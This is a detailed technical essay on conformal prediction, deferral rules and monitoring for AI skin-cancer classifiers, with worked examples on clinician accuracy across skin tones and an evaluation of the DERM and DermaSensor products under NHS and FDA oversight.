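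This works only if the classifier's error rates stay the same. In Shakir and colleagues' test, the share of basal cell carcinomas that the classifier recognised fell from 79% to 65%. A similar calculation with their published rates, treating the other three diagnoses as one group, puts the share of basal cell carcinomas among the phone photographs at 51% instead of the actual 61%. Even with the correct weights, 1,000 calibration images would have counted as only about 135, because basal cell carcinomas would have needed a weight of nearly 12. Class-wise thresholds avoid the weights, if there are enough calibration cases of each disease.

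If the deferral rule uses the classifier's probabilities, these also need adjusting when the frequencies of diagnoses change. Podkopaev and Ramdas multiply each probability by the weight of its diagnosis and rescale the results to add up to 1. If squamous cell carcinoma is twice as common at the new clinic, its probability for the spot on the cheek rises from 0.27 to 0.43. The probability of basal cell carcinoma falls from 0.51 to 0.40, so squamous cell carcinoma becomes the top diagnosis.

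Reweighting has had mixed results on real medical data. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* moved a classifier of pancreatic tumours to a different group of patients. Coverage was 84.7% both with and without reweighting, against a target of 95%. *KMM-CP* (2026), which predicts the properties of molecules, found that common ways of estimating the weights corrected only part of the shortfall in coverage. The method it proposes came closer to the target. Reweighted thresholds still need to be checked on some local labelled cases.

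### Updating the threshold as results arrive

A clinic can also adjust the threshold continually. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the miscoverage level after each case:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here err is 1 if the last set missed the recorded diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a 10% target and their step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next set longer. A hit raises it by 0.05 points, so nine hits cancel one miss.

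The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. After *T* cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With these settings, the bound is 181/*T*, so it takes about 3,600 patients to guarantee coverage within 5 points of the target. A step size of 0.05 cuts this to 380 patients, but three misses in a row would push the level below zero, and the next patient's list would contain every diagnosis. The guarantee also covers only the average over time, so a system could meet it by alternating between lists that are too short and too long. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), presents a method that adapts when the size of the shift changes.

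Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, where the true outcome is known the next day. Biopsy results take longer, and many lesions are never biopsied. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends the update to results that arrive up to a fixed number of rounds late. Malignant results may arrive sooner than benign ones, but the theory restricts how the chance of ever getting a result can depend on the case. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) covers systems that can track only a limited number of pending cases at once, much like a clinic with few follow-up appointments.

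Deferral causes a more serious problem. The clinician diagnoses the deferred cases, but the cases that the program answers may never get a second opinion. Updating the threshold on the deferred cases alone would tune it to the wrong patients. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation, in which the system either gives a set or asks for the correct label, but not both. Its method sends each case to the expert with the same small probability, whatever the classifier's confidence, and gives each expert label extra weight to make up for the unchecked cases.

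For *T* cases, the method uses true labels for a share of about *T*<sup>−1/3</sup>, which is 10% of 1,000 patients or 5% of 8,000. Average coverage falls short of the chosen level by an amount that shrinks at the same rate. The paper also proves that choosing the cases more cleverly cannot improve the worst-case guarantee. It does not test the method on skin images, but its main lesson carries over well, since labelling a small random sample of cases is a small burden compared with an undetected failure.

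### How many cases it takes to notice a fall

A clinic that monitors coverage needs enough labelled cases to tell a real fall from bad luck. Take a one-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a fall from 90% to 84% with 80% probability. The standard formula gives

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.90\times0.10}+0.842\sqrt{0.84\times0.16}}{0.90-0.84}\right)^2\approx 180$$

With 180 cases, the clinic expects 18 misses and should raise the alarm at 25. A smaller fall takes many more cases to detect.

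| Coverage falls from 90% to | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| 87% | 670 |
| 84% | 180 |
| 80% | 70 |

These numbers apply to each group that the clinic wants to check. Checking all six Fitzpatrick skin types takes 180 cases each, or 1,080 in all. If type VI makes up 4% of patients, as in Fitzpatrick17k, finding 180 of them takes about 4,500 consecutive patients. Six tests also have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, and keeping that chance at 5% raises the number to about 290 cases per skin type. For a cancer that accounts for 2% of lesions, finding 180 cases would take about 9,000 lesions, so clinics would probably have to pool their data.

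Some warning signs can be detected without knowing the patients' diagnoses. In Shakir and colleagues' test, the share of singletons fell from 51% to 26%, which a clinic could notice after about 25 patients. However, the system can fail without these signs appearing. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, coverage fell from 97% to between 22% and 25% on records from a different source. Two of the models still gave singletons for 99% or 100% of patients, and about three quarters of those singletons were wrong.

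### Why biopsied lesions give a biased picture

Biopsy results are the easiest labelled cases to collect, but doctors mostly biopsy lesions that look suspicious. In PAD-UFES-20, 58.4% of lesions had a biopsy, including every cancer. A melanoma that a doctor mistook for a mole and did not biopsy would be labelled a mole in the dataset.

The resulting bias can make measured coverage too low or too high. Ordinary moles are easy to classify and rarely biopsied, so coverage among biopsied lesions is likely to be lower than among all lesions. For melanoma, the worst errors can go uncounted. Suppose a clinic sees 100 melanomas and the prediction sets miss 12. The program clears eight of the 12 as harmless, and nobody biopsies them. The sets missed only four of the 92 melanomas that were biopsied, so measured coverage is 96%, although the true figure is 88%.

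To correct this, the clinic has to check a random sample of the lesions that the program cleared, through a dermatologist's examination and follow-up, or a biopsy where there is a reason for one. More biopsies of suspicious lesions would not help. Each checked case is weighted to represent the unchecked ones as well, so if the clinic checks one in ten, each gets a weight of 10.

Rare errors are still easy to miss. If the program clears 600 lesions, eight of which are melanomas, a 10% sample has a 43% chance of containing none of them. The weights also reduce the effective sample size. Suppose a clinic with 1,000 patients defers 300, all of whom get a diagnosis, and checks 70 (10%) of the 700 that the program answered. Its 370 labelled cases count as about 137 for measuring overall coverage, fewer than the 180 it needs. Checking 20% of the answered cases raises the effective sample size to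 about 263.

A monitoring plan could look like this:

1. Before launch, run the system on consecutive local patients without acting on its answers. Use about 1,000 diagnosed cases to recalibrate the sets and certify the deferral threshold.

2. Every week, track the answer rate, the share of singletons and the average set size, separately for each camera and skin type. Also photograph some lesions twice. When Young and colleagues compared repeated photographs of 79 lesions from the same teledermatology service, the answer changed between melanoma and mole for 24 of them.

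3. Check a fixed random share of the answered cases, starting at 20%, and record every diagnosis that is not on the list.

4. Test coverage each time another 180 effective cases have come in. Twelve tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, so a clinic that tests often needs a stricter level and more cases per test.

5. After an alarm, or any change of camera, software or referral pattern, send every case to a clinician until the system has passed a new local calibration.

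## Presenting deferred cases to clinicians

Sending a case to a clinician prevents a mistake only if the clinician gets it right and the program would have got it wrong. The program's low confidence doesn't guarantee this, because a lesion that confuses a classifier may confuse a doctor too. If the program defers a share *d* of all cases, then

$$\text{fall in total error} = d\,(e_{\text{program}}-e_{\text{clinician}})$$

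where both error rates refer to the deferred cases alone. A clinician's average error over all patients is the wrong number to use here.

### When the deferred cases are hard for everyone

Suppose the program and the clinicians would each misdiagnose 20% of 1,000 lesions. The program diagnoses 600 of them, making 30 mistakes, and defers the other 400, of which it would have misdiagnosed 170. If the deferred lesions are hard for people too, clinicians would misdiagnose more than 20% of them, and a developer who assumed 20% would greatly underestimate the number of mistakes.

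| | Program alone | Clinicians wrong on 20% of deferred cases | Clinicians wrong on 40% of deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes among the 600 answered | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Mistakes among the 400 deferred | 170 | 80 | 160 |
| Total error | 20% | 11% | 19% |

In the last column, clinicians read 400 lesions and the total falls by 10 mistakes.

People and models probably find some of the same cases hard. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which lay volunteers working without help did worse on the items for which the model's prediction sets were longer. Unlike those volunteers, clinicians can look at a lesion from several angles, ask how long it has been there, and take a biopsy. A dermatologist who gets only the photograph that the program had loses most of these advantages, so a developer should measure clinicians'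 errors on deferred cases under the conditions in which clinicians will see them.

### How well physicians diagnose from a photograph

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of participants from 39 countries, including 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians. The test used 364 photographs of 46 diseases, mainly rashes such as eczema and Lyme disease, but also cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like a rash. Physicians typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph, without any patient history. The main analysis covers the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians who passed an attention check and completed ten images.

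The dermatologists' diagnoses included the correct one 38% of the time, and the primary-care physicians' 19%. These figures are low partly because the physicians had only one image and no list of options to choose from. The figures shouldn't be applied to suspicious moles, which the test did not include.

Physicians' first diagnosis was right less often on dark skin (types V and VI) than on light skin (types I to IV), by 5 percentage points for dermatologists and 3 points for primary-care physicians. Among dermatologists, the gap was 18 to 20 points for eczema, Lyme disease and pityriasis rosea, a common harmless rash. Dermatologists also chose biopsy less often for lymphoma on dark skin, and more often for eczema and pityriasis rosea, which seldom need one.

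After typing their diagnoses, the physicians saw one disease suggested by a program, which they could ignore, add to their list or put first. Half of them got suggestions from a real network that was right 47% of the time. The others got suggestions from a version whose accuracy the researchers had raised to 84% by correcting 65% of the network's mistakes. The table shows how the real network affected diagnosis of the eight main diseases.

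| | Dermatologists | Primary-care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, before the suggestion | 27% | 13% |
| First diagnosis right, after | 36% | 22% |
| Any listed diagnosis right, before | 37% | 17% |
| Any listed diagnosis right, after | 60% | 47% |

These gains would probably be smaller in a clinic. The network chose among eight diseases and "other", whereas the physicians had to consider hundreds of possibilities, and those eight diseases made up 78% of the test images.

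The network's suggestions also widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin by about 5 percentage points among primary-care physicians, but not significantly among dermatologists. The network's own accuracy does not obviously explain this, since it was right on 58% of the main-disease images of dark skin and 56% of those of light skin. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary-care physicians know less about which diagnoses they can rule out on dark skin, so they make worse use of suggestions there.

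### Deferring more patients with dark skin

These results matter for a system that defers some groups more than others. Suppose the program in the earlier example, which defers 30% of patients with lighter skin and 60% of patients with darker skin, gets 5% of the remaining cases wrong in both groups. Suppose also that clinicians get 30% of the deferred cases wrong on lighter skin and 35% on darker skin, a gap like the one in the physicians' first diagnoses.

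| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Errors from answered cases | 0.70 × 5% = 3.5% | 0.40 × 5% = 2% |
| Errors from deferred cases | 0.30 × 30% = 9% | 0.60 × 35% = 21% |
| Total error | 12.5% | 23% |

A report on the program alone would show a 5% error rate for both groups, even though patients with darker skin get a wrong diagnosis almost twice as often as patients with lighter skin. Clinicians' higher error rate on darker skin accounts for 3 of the 10.5 percentage points between the groups. The rest is because a larger share of patients with darker skin have hard cases.

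Deferral may still be the better choice for patients with darker skin. If the program would have got half of the deferred cases wrong, answering every case would give these patients a total error of 32%. The benefit depends on who reads the deferred cases. Primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, while the researchers found no such link among dermatologists. It therefore seems sensible to send deferred cases on dark skin to dermatologists, and to be wary of giving primary-care physicians AI suggestions on them.

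Waiting times can add to the inequality. The average wait for a dermatologist in the United States is 36 days, according to *Deep learning models across the range of skin disease*. If every deferred patient waited that long and everyone else got an immediate answer, the average wait would be about 11 days for patients with lighter skin and 22 for those with darker skin.

### Training the rule on clinicians' answers

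Learning to defer takes into account who will receive the case, which a confidence threshold does not. The developer trains the program on images that have both a recorded diagnosis and a clinician's answer, so that it learns where the clinician tends to be right. The ideal rule is to defer when the clinician's chance of being right on an image is at least as high as the probability of the program's top diagnosis.

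Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, build on a training method that Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020. It adds "defer" to the list of diagnoses as one more option, so that the softmax also gives deferral a share of the total. The loss for one training image, which the network tries to make small, is

$$-\log q_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

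Here *q<sub>y</sub>* is the share given to the recorded diagnosis and *m* is the clinician's answer. The second term counts only if the clinician was right. Training therefore always rewards weight on the recorded diagnosis, but rewards weight on "defer" only for images the clinician got right.

For the spot on the cheek, suppose a clinician has a 70% chance of being right. A perfectly trained network would divide both 0.70 and each diagnosis's probability by 1.70. Basal cell carcinoma then gets 0.51/1.70 = 0.30 and deferral gets 0.70/1.70 = 0.41, so the program defers. The clinician's chance of being right is *q*/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share for deferral. Here that is 0.41/0.59, or about 70%.

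That formula can give impossible probabilities when the network isn't perfect. For example, if the network gives deferral a share of 0.60, the formula puts the clinician's chance of being right at 150%. With several clinicians, an error in one estimate also affects the others. Verma and colleagues avoid this by training a separate yes-or-no output for each option, which always gives a probability between 0 and 1. The program answers if its top probability is higher than every clinician's estimated chance of being right. Otherwise, it sends the case to the clinician with the highest chance.

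They tested both versions on HAM10000, a collection of dermoscopic images, with two to ten simulated experts, adding more accurate experts each time. The softmax version was sometimes less accurate than the classifier alone, even after better experts had joined, while the version with separate outputs never was. This shows how much the method depends on estimating each expert's accuracy correctly.

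If extra opinions are easy to get, the program can ask several experts and take a majority vote. Verma and colleagues use conformal prediction to choose the panel, so the prediction set contains experts instead of diagnoses. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, not on skin lesions. Each of ten simulated experts was perfect on some categories and mostly wrong on the others. When only one or two experts knew the answer, the conformal panels were right about 90% of the time, compared with under 80% for a fixed panel of five. With three or more such experts, the two methods did equally well. The guarantee covers only whether the panel includes the right experts, so its vote can still be wrong.

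The physician study provides some support for panels. The dermatologists' most common first diagnosis for an image was right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for a single dermatologist's first diagnosis.

Learning to defer requires clinicians' answers on many training images, and those answers may not reflect the strengths of new staff. Groh and colleagues collected 14,261 answers from physicians, but on only 364 images, which is too few to train a network. Learning to defer also aims for the best total accuracy, with no limit on errors. If the program has a 40% chance of being right and the clinician 35%, the program answers, although neither should be trusted and the patient probably needs a biopsy. A safer design would still use the certified threshold to decide whether to defer, and use the learned estimates only to decide who reads the case.

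### What people do with prediction sets

Several trials have tested whether prediction sets help people make decisions. The trials described here recruited lay people online and mostly used everyday images, so dermatologists may behave differently.

Cresswell and colleagues asked each volunteer to recognise an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, name the emotion in an online comment, or sort names in a sentence into types such as "athlete" or "company". For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's three most probable answers, and 50 saw conformal sets, which contained the correct answer about as often as the three answers did, between 92% and 98% of the time.

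People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the fixed list of three answers in every task, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the fixed list. Accuracy with conformal sets fell to 56.9% when the sets were poorly tuned and averaged 2.77 emotions instead of 2.49. The sets were also less useful when they came from a weaker model, and people did worse with sets than without on some objects that the model classified poorly. The sets had no consistent effect on speed.

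People gained most from singletons, the prediction sets with only one label. A system that answers those cases itself would therefore defer the cases where sets help clinicians least. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was also more accurate than people who were shown prediction sets. On the emotion task it was right 67.2% of the time, so deferring every case to people would have lowered accuracy.

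Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) set a harder task in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. About 600 people each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories. They worked either without help or with the model's top prediction, its top ten predictions, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. Most photographs had blur, snow or frost added to imitate images unlike the model's training data.

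Prediction sets were more useful on difficult images than on easy ones, especially if the images were distorted. On difficult, undistorted images, people did better with short sets than with long ones. With sets averaging eight categories, their accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 64.5% with the top ten predictions and 55.6% with only the top prediction. With sets averaging about 51 categories, accuracy was 52.8%. On easy, distorted images, accuracy was lowest with sets, at 79.5%, compared with 89.6% with a single prediction.

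The difficult distorted images are probably the closest to a pile of deferred cases:

| Average set size | No help | Top prediction | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

In the second row, people did equally well without help and with sets, but scored 22 points lower with the top-ten list. That list contained the right category for only 20% of these images, so it mostly misled people. Zhang and colleagues suggest withholding predictions in such cases.

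Another question is whether people should be free to answer outside the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this with 2,751 people who sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories. Some had to choose from the set, and others could also answer outside it. Those who had to stay within the set were more accurate at every competitive setting of α.

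I would not apply this restriction to deferred lesions. In that experiment, the classifier was right 84.8% of the time and people working alone 76.0%, so it helped to follow the classifier. Deferral is meant for cases where the clinician does better. A rule that stopped a doctor from diagnosing melanoma because the program had left it out would also be hard to defend.

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study the harm caused by restricting people to the options in a prediction set. They count a case as harm if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. For example, if the sets miss the right diagnosis in 60 of 400 deferred cases, and clinicians would have got 24 of those 60 right alone, the restriction causes 24 harms. Their method keeps the rate of harm below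 a limit the user chooses, but they found a trade-off between reducing harm and improving accuracy.

### Is a prediction set a differential diagnosis?

One argument for showing conformal sets to doctors is that the sets resemble a doctor's own differential diagnosis. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) tested how close the resemblance is, using cell samples from cervical screening in rural Kenya. There were four possible labels: normal, low-grade change, high-grade change and artefact. Four experts each labelled the same 438 test images, and their agreement was only fair (kappa 0.32). For each image, the researchers compared the conformal set with the set of labels the experts had given.

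Coverage, the usual check, looked good: at a 95% target, the sets contained the experts' majority label for 89% to 98% of images across three conformal methods and three networks. But the sets matched the experts' labels exactly on only about a third of images, and many included labels that no expert had chosen. In one combination of method and network, coverage was 97%, but on average 37% of the labels in a set were ones that no expert chose. High coverage is easy to reach when sets average about 2.5 of the four possible labels.

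In the best combination, the prediction set was as long as the experts' list of diagnoses on 93% of images, but the two lists were identical on only 29%. The agreement in length supports using set size as a sign of ambiguity, but the frequent differences in content are a reason to be careful about presenting each listed diagnosis as a serious possibility.

Exact agreement is a strict test, though. Each expert gave only one label per image, so their combined list may leave out possibilities they had considered. Doctors' own differentials also include wrong diagnoses. In Groh and colleagues' study, dermatologists' lists of up to three diagnoses included 1.4 wrong ones on average. More importantly, a doctor can include a diagnosis because it would be dangerous to miss, while an ordinary conformal set includes whatever scores below the threshold. Class-wise thresholds with a stricter α for cancers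 make conformal sets more like doctors' differentials.

### What to show on a deferred case

The simplest option is to show the clinician only the photograph and the patient's history. This avoids anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But it also withholds whatever the program got right, and Groh and colleagues' results suggest that this can be a lot.

Showing the set keeps that information but leaves unclear how the clinician should use it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes the best use of a prediction set as "underdefined". For example, a set might contain a mole and a melanoma, with the earlier costs of 100 for a missed cancer and 5 for an unnecessary biopsy. If melanoma has a probability of 2%, the expected cost is 2 for clearing the lesion and 4.9 for a biopsy. At 20%, the expected costs are 20 and 4, so a biopsy becomes the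 better action even though the set is the same. Showing the probability of cancer would help, provided that the developer has checked its calibration on local cases.

A third option is to add the reason for deferral. For the spot on the cheek, with the class-wise set from earlier, the screen could read: "Cancer not ruled out. Basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma are the leading candidates; melanoma is unlikely but still possible." For the blurred rash with an empty set, it could prompt the clinician to take a new photograph. The trials above did not compare sets with and without reasons, so the case for including them rests on common sense. A reason shows the clinician whether to look harder, retake the image or take a biopsy, which a list of diagnoses does not.

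The screen should not show the overall coverage figure with a deferred set, because coverage can be lower among deferred cases. If overall coverage is 90%, and the half of cases that the program answers have 95% coverage, the deferred half have 85%. The clinician should also know how common cancer is among deferred cases. In the earlier general-practice example, the program cleared 601 of 1,000 lesions, and 49 of the remaining 399 (12%) were cancers, compared with 5% of all the clinic's lesions.

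Anchoring depends partly on when clinicians see the suggestion. In Groh and colleagues' study, physicians gave their own diagnoses first. When the suggestion was wrong, they replaced a correct first diagnosis with it less than 2% of the time. But when all their own diagnoses were wrong too, dermatologists put the wrong suggestion first 10% of the time and primary-care physicians 14%. Deferral tends to select cases like these. Moving the "update my top prediction" button from the top to the bottom lowered the accuracy of the first diagnosis by 12 percentage points for dermatologists and 7 for primary-care physicians, which is about as large as the 9-point gain from the real network's suggestions.

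The clinician could reasonably record a diagnosis first, then see the reason for deferral and the prediction set, with cancers at the top and the other diagnoses grouped by what they would require. This arrangement fits the rule-in and rule-out uses that Lu and colleagues drew from interviews with clinicians. It also gives developers the unaided diagnoses they need to check whether deferral helps.

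Long sets need a separate rule, since few doctors would read 27 diagnoses for every patient, the earlier average on Fitzpatrick17k. Cutting such a list to the top five would lose the coverage guarantee and could hide a melanoma in sixth place. Beyond a certain length, it seems better to show only the reason for deferral and any cancers that the program could not rule out. Zhang and colleagues' results favour sets of about eight over sets of about 50 but don't give an exact limit, so a clinic would have to test one with its own doctors.

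### How much reading is left

The deferral rate understates the clinicians' workload, because someone also has to check a sample of the cases that the program answers. If the program defers a share *d* and clinicians check a share *s* of the rest, they read

$$d + s\,(1-d)$$

of all cases. With 40% deferral and the 20% checks proposed earlier for monitoring, this is 52%. At the 88.5% deferral rate that Shakir and colleagues' combined rule reached on smartphone photographs, it is 91%.

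The saving in time is smaller still, because deferred cases take longer. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, people were slower on items with larger sets, whether or not they saw the sets. If a clinician needs three minutes for a hard lesion and one minute for an easy one, reading all 1,000 lesions (400 hard and 600 easy) would take 30 hours. With the program, clinicians would spend 20 hours on the hard lesions, which it defers to them, and 2 hours on the checks, a saving of 27%. If recording a diagnosis before seeing the set adds half a minute to each deferred case, the saving drops to about 16%.

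A clinic can reduce the time doctors spend on deferred cases by lowering the confidence threshold, but then the program answers more of the cases it is likely to get wrong. The clinic could also skip the separate first diagnosis when the prediction set contains only cancers, since the next step is usually a biopsy whichever cancer the doctor suspects.

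## Judging whether the system is safe to use on patients

An assessor deciding whether a clinic may use a deferral system needs to know which patients it could harm. A patient with cancer could be wrongly cleared, or could wait too long for a specialist after the system defers the case. A patient with a harmless lesion could have a needless biopsy. Average accuracy doesn't measure any of these harms, and reducing one often increases another. For example, a system that clears fewer lesions misses fewer cancers but sends more harmless lesions to biopsy.

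### Hazards and the numbers that reveal them

| Hazard | Number that reveals it | Evidence by cancer type | Evidence by skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program clears a cancer | Share of cancers that it clears | Biopsy-confirmed cases, counted separately for melanoma, squamous cell and basal cell carcinoma | The same counts for types I–II, III–IV and V–VI, with human review of every case where numbers are too small |
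| Patients trust an unreliable all-clear | Share of cleared lesions that are cancers | Follow-up of a random sample of cleared lesions, recording the type of any cancer | The same share for each skin type, with an upper bound |
| A deferred patient with cancer waits too long | Days from photograph to specialist, for patients with cancer | Longest waits for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, as well as averages | Deferral rate and waiting time for each skin type |
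| A patient has a needless biopsy | Biopsies for each cancer found | Harmless lesions biopsied, by the cancer that the program suspected | Biopsies per cancer found, for each skin type |
| The program cannot assess the lesion | Share of patients excluded, and their waiting times | Cancers among excluded lesions, including those missing from the program's list | Exclusion rate for each skin type |
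| A clinician follows a wrong suggestion | How often clinicians drop a correct diagnosis after seeing the output | Correct cancer diagnoses dropped | The same rate for each skin type |
| A new camera, clinic or software version lowers performance | All the numbers above, measured again | New local cases of each cancer | New local cases of each skin type |

Checking the first row takes the most cases. As with a certified threshold, showing that the program clears fewer than 5% of melanomas takes at least 59 melanomas with no misses, or 93 with one miss.

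### DERM, a program that discharges patients

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, sorts urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in England's National Health Service (NHS). Only 6% of these referrals turn out to be cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) by NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use.

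Staff photograph the lesion through a dermoscopic lens attached to a smartphone. DERM then gives it one of seven labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, intraepidermal carcinoma (an early cancer confined to the top layer of skin), actinic keratosis, atypical mole or benign. If a lesion has features of several types, it gets the most serious label. Patients with a benign label leave the urgent pathway with advice on when to seek help again. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the images.

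In a published *Response* to critics, DERM's developers give their minimum targets for sensitivity, the share of cancers that the program flags. The targets are 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma, intraepidermal carcinoma and actinic keratosis. They resemble the class-wise rule of clearing a lesion only when its prediction set contains no cancer, and correspond to miscoverage levels of 5% and 10%.

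Three studies compared DERM with dermatologists. The table also gives specificity, the share of lesions without cancer that a test does not flag.

| Study | Comparison | Sensitivity, DERM | Sensitivity, dermatologists | Specificity, DERM | Specificity, dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 | Face-to-face examination | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |
| DERM-005 | Review of photographs | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
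| Manchester, biopsied lesions only | Face-to-face examination | 95.3% | 88.5% | 21% | 61% |

The first two rows come from NICE, which found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do. But neither study tested whether DERM and dermatologists were equivalent, and in DERM-005 the 95% confidence interval for DERM's sensitivity ran from 84.7% to 98.1%. NICE was also concerned that DERM-003 relied on a single dermatologist to diagnose lesions that were not biopsied.

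The third row is from Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*. They followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at their hospital trust. The low specificity is misleading, because dermatologists rarely biopsy the harmless lesions that are easiest to recognise.

The published percentages imply about 149 biopsy-confirmed cancers, of which DERM labelled seven as something other than cancer. It labelled three of these, including an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis, so the patients still saw a dermatologist. Earnshaw and colleagues warn that a clinic that gives this label low priority could delay such patients considerably. DERM labelled the other four, one squamous cell and three basal cell carcinomas, as benign. It would have discharged these patients if used alone, but a human reviewer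 referred them on.

These four cancers were among about 311 lesions that DERM had labelled as potential discharges and a dermatologist then reviewed remotely, so at least 1.3% of those lesions were cancers. With so few cases, the plausible range is about 0.4% to 3.3%. The true rate could be higher, since the reviewers discharged 231 of these patients without a biopsy. The company's monitoring gives a better figure. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports that, by the company's own data, DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and "rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". This presumably means that 0.5% of cleared lesions are cancers. A program that cleared referrals at random would be right 94% of the time, so 99.5% is less impressive than it sounds but still a large improvement.

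A small error rate can still mean many missed cancers when a system is used nationally. The NHS in England had more than 650,000 urgent skin cancer referrals in 2023/24, and NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* estimates that DERM could discharge around 30% of cases. If DERM assessed every referral and 0.5% of those it discharged had cancer, it would miss cancer in about 975 people a year. Dermatologists also miss cancers, and 120,000 people in 2023/24 waited longer than the 28-day standard for an answer. Whether DERM causes more harm than it prevents therefore depends on how it compares with dermatologists and whether the time it frees shortens those waits.

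DERM's effect on waiting times is less certain than its sensitivity. Earnshaw and colleagues found that 22% of patients left the pathway before seeing a dermatologist in person, when a human reviewed every proposed discharge. Skin Analytics estimates up to a third for the new region, but the same announcement also gives a figure of up to 40%. About a quarter of lesions on the pathway are unsuitable for DERM, for instance because hair covers them or they are on the palms, soles or nails. NICE's experts were concerned that patients with painful inflammatory conditions would move from the urgent queue to the routine one without a diagnosis.

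### What the DERM studies show about dark skin

People with black skin made up 0% of participants in DERM-003 and 1% in DERM-005. In the Manchester study, 20 of the 1,230 lesions were from patients recorded as Asian or African, although ethnicity was unknown for another 195. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covered 14,500 cases at two NHS hospitals, including all six Fitzpatrick skin types. Company data on types V and VI showed no missed cancers, but NICE considered the numbers too small to be conclusive.

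A record without misses is weak evidence of safety when it covers few cancers. If DERM caught ten out of ten cancers, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancers are in Black and Asian patients, so a study would need about 12,000 consecutive skin cancers to find 59 in these groups. DERM also cannot assess lesions on the palms and soles, which are more common in Black and Asian patients and carry a higher risk of cancer.

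NICE allowed DERM for three years on condition that a health professional reviews every case in people with black or brown skin and the company collects evidence throughout. NICE also calls for regular monitoring of accuracy. NHS England adds that patients should give informed consent and that new sites should consider starting with a clinician's second read of each case. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes NICE's safeguards as guidance that hospitals can consider locally. That seems too relaxed for people with black or brown skin, for whom there is the least evidence.

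NICE last reviewed the guidance on March 17, 2026, and left its recommendations unchanged. In the accompanying *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, NICE now names Fitzpatrick types V and VI and asks for data on DERM both with and without human review. It also moved the direct comparison with dermatologists' reading of photographs from essential to supporting evidence. That looks premature, since no study has tested for equivalence.

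Use of DERM is growing. It was already in 25 NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) when the South East, a region of 9 million people, began introducing it in all 18 of its trusts. In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) launched DERM Zero, which makes autonomous assessments using an ordinary smartphone. Results from dermoscopic images are weak evidence for this version, because confidence thresholds performed badly when Shakir and colleagues moved to phone photographs. An assessor should ask for new studies with the phones that patients will use.

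### DermaSensor and the US approach

DermaSensor, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in January 2024, has a more limited role. This handheld device shines light into a lesion and analyses the light that returns, rather than a photograph. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for DermaSensor* (2024) limits it to physicians without training in skin cancer diagnosis, as a second opinion on a lesion they already find suspicious. Innolitics reports that the device shows either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", the latter with a score from 1 to 10. Unlike DERM, it never discharges patients, but a false "Monitor" result could persuade a doctor not to refer.

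Brusco (2024) reports that in the main study of more than 1,000 patients, the device flagged 96% of 224 skin cancers, and 97% of its negative results were benign. These figures imply about nine missed cancers and roughly 300 negative results, so most patients without cancer must have had a positive result. In a separate study, 108 physicians missed 18% of cancers without the device and 9% with it. This finding is more useful because it measures the decision that affects the patient.

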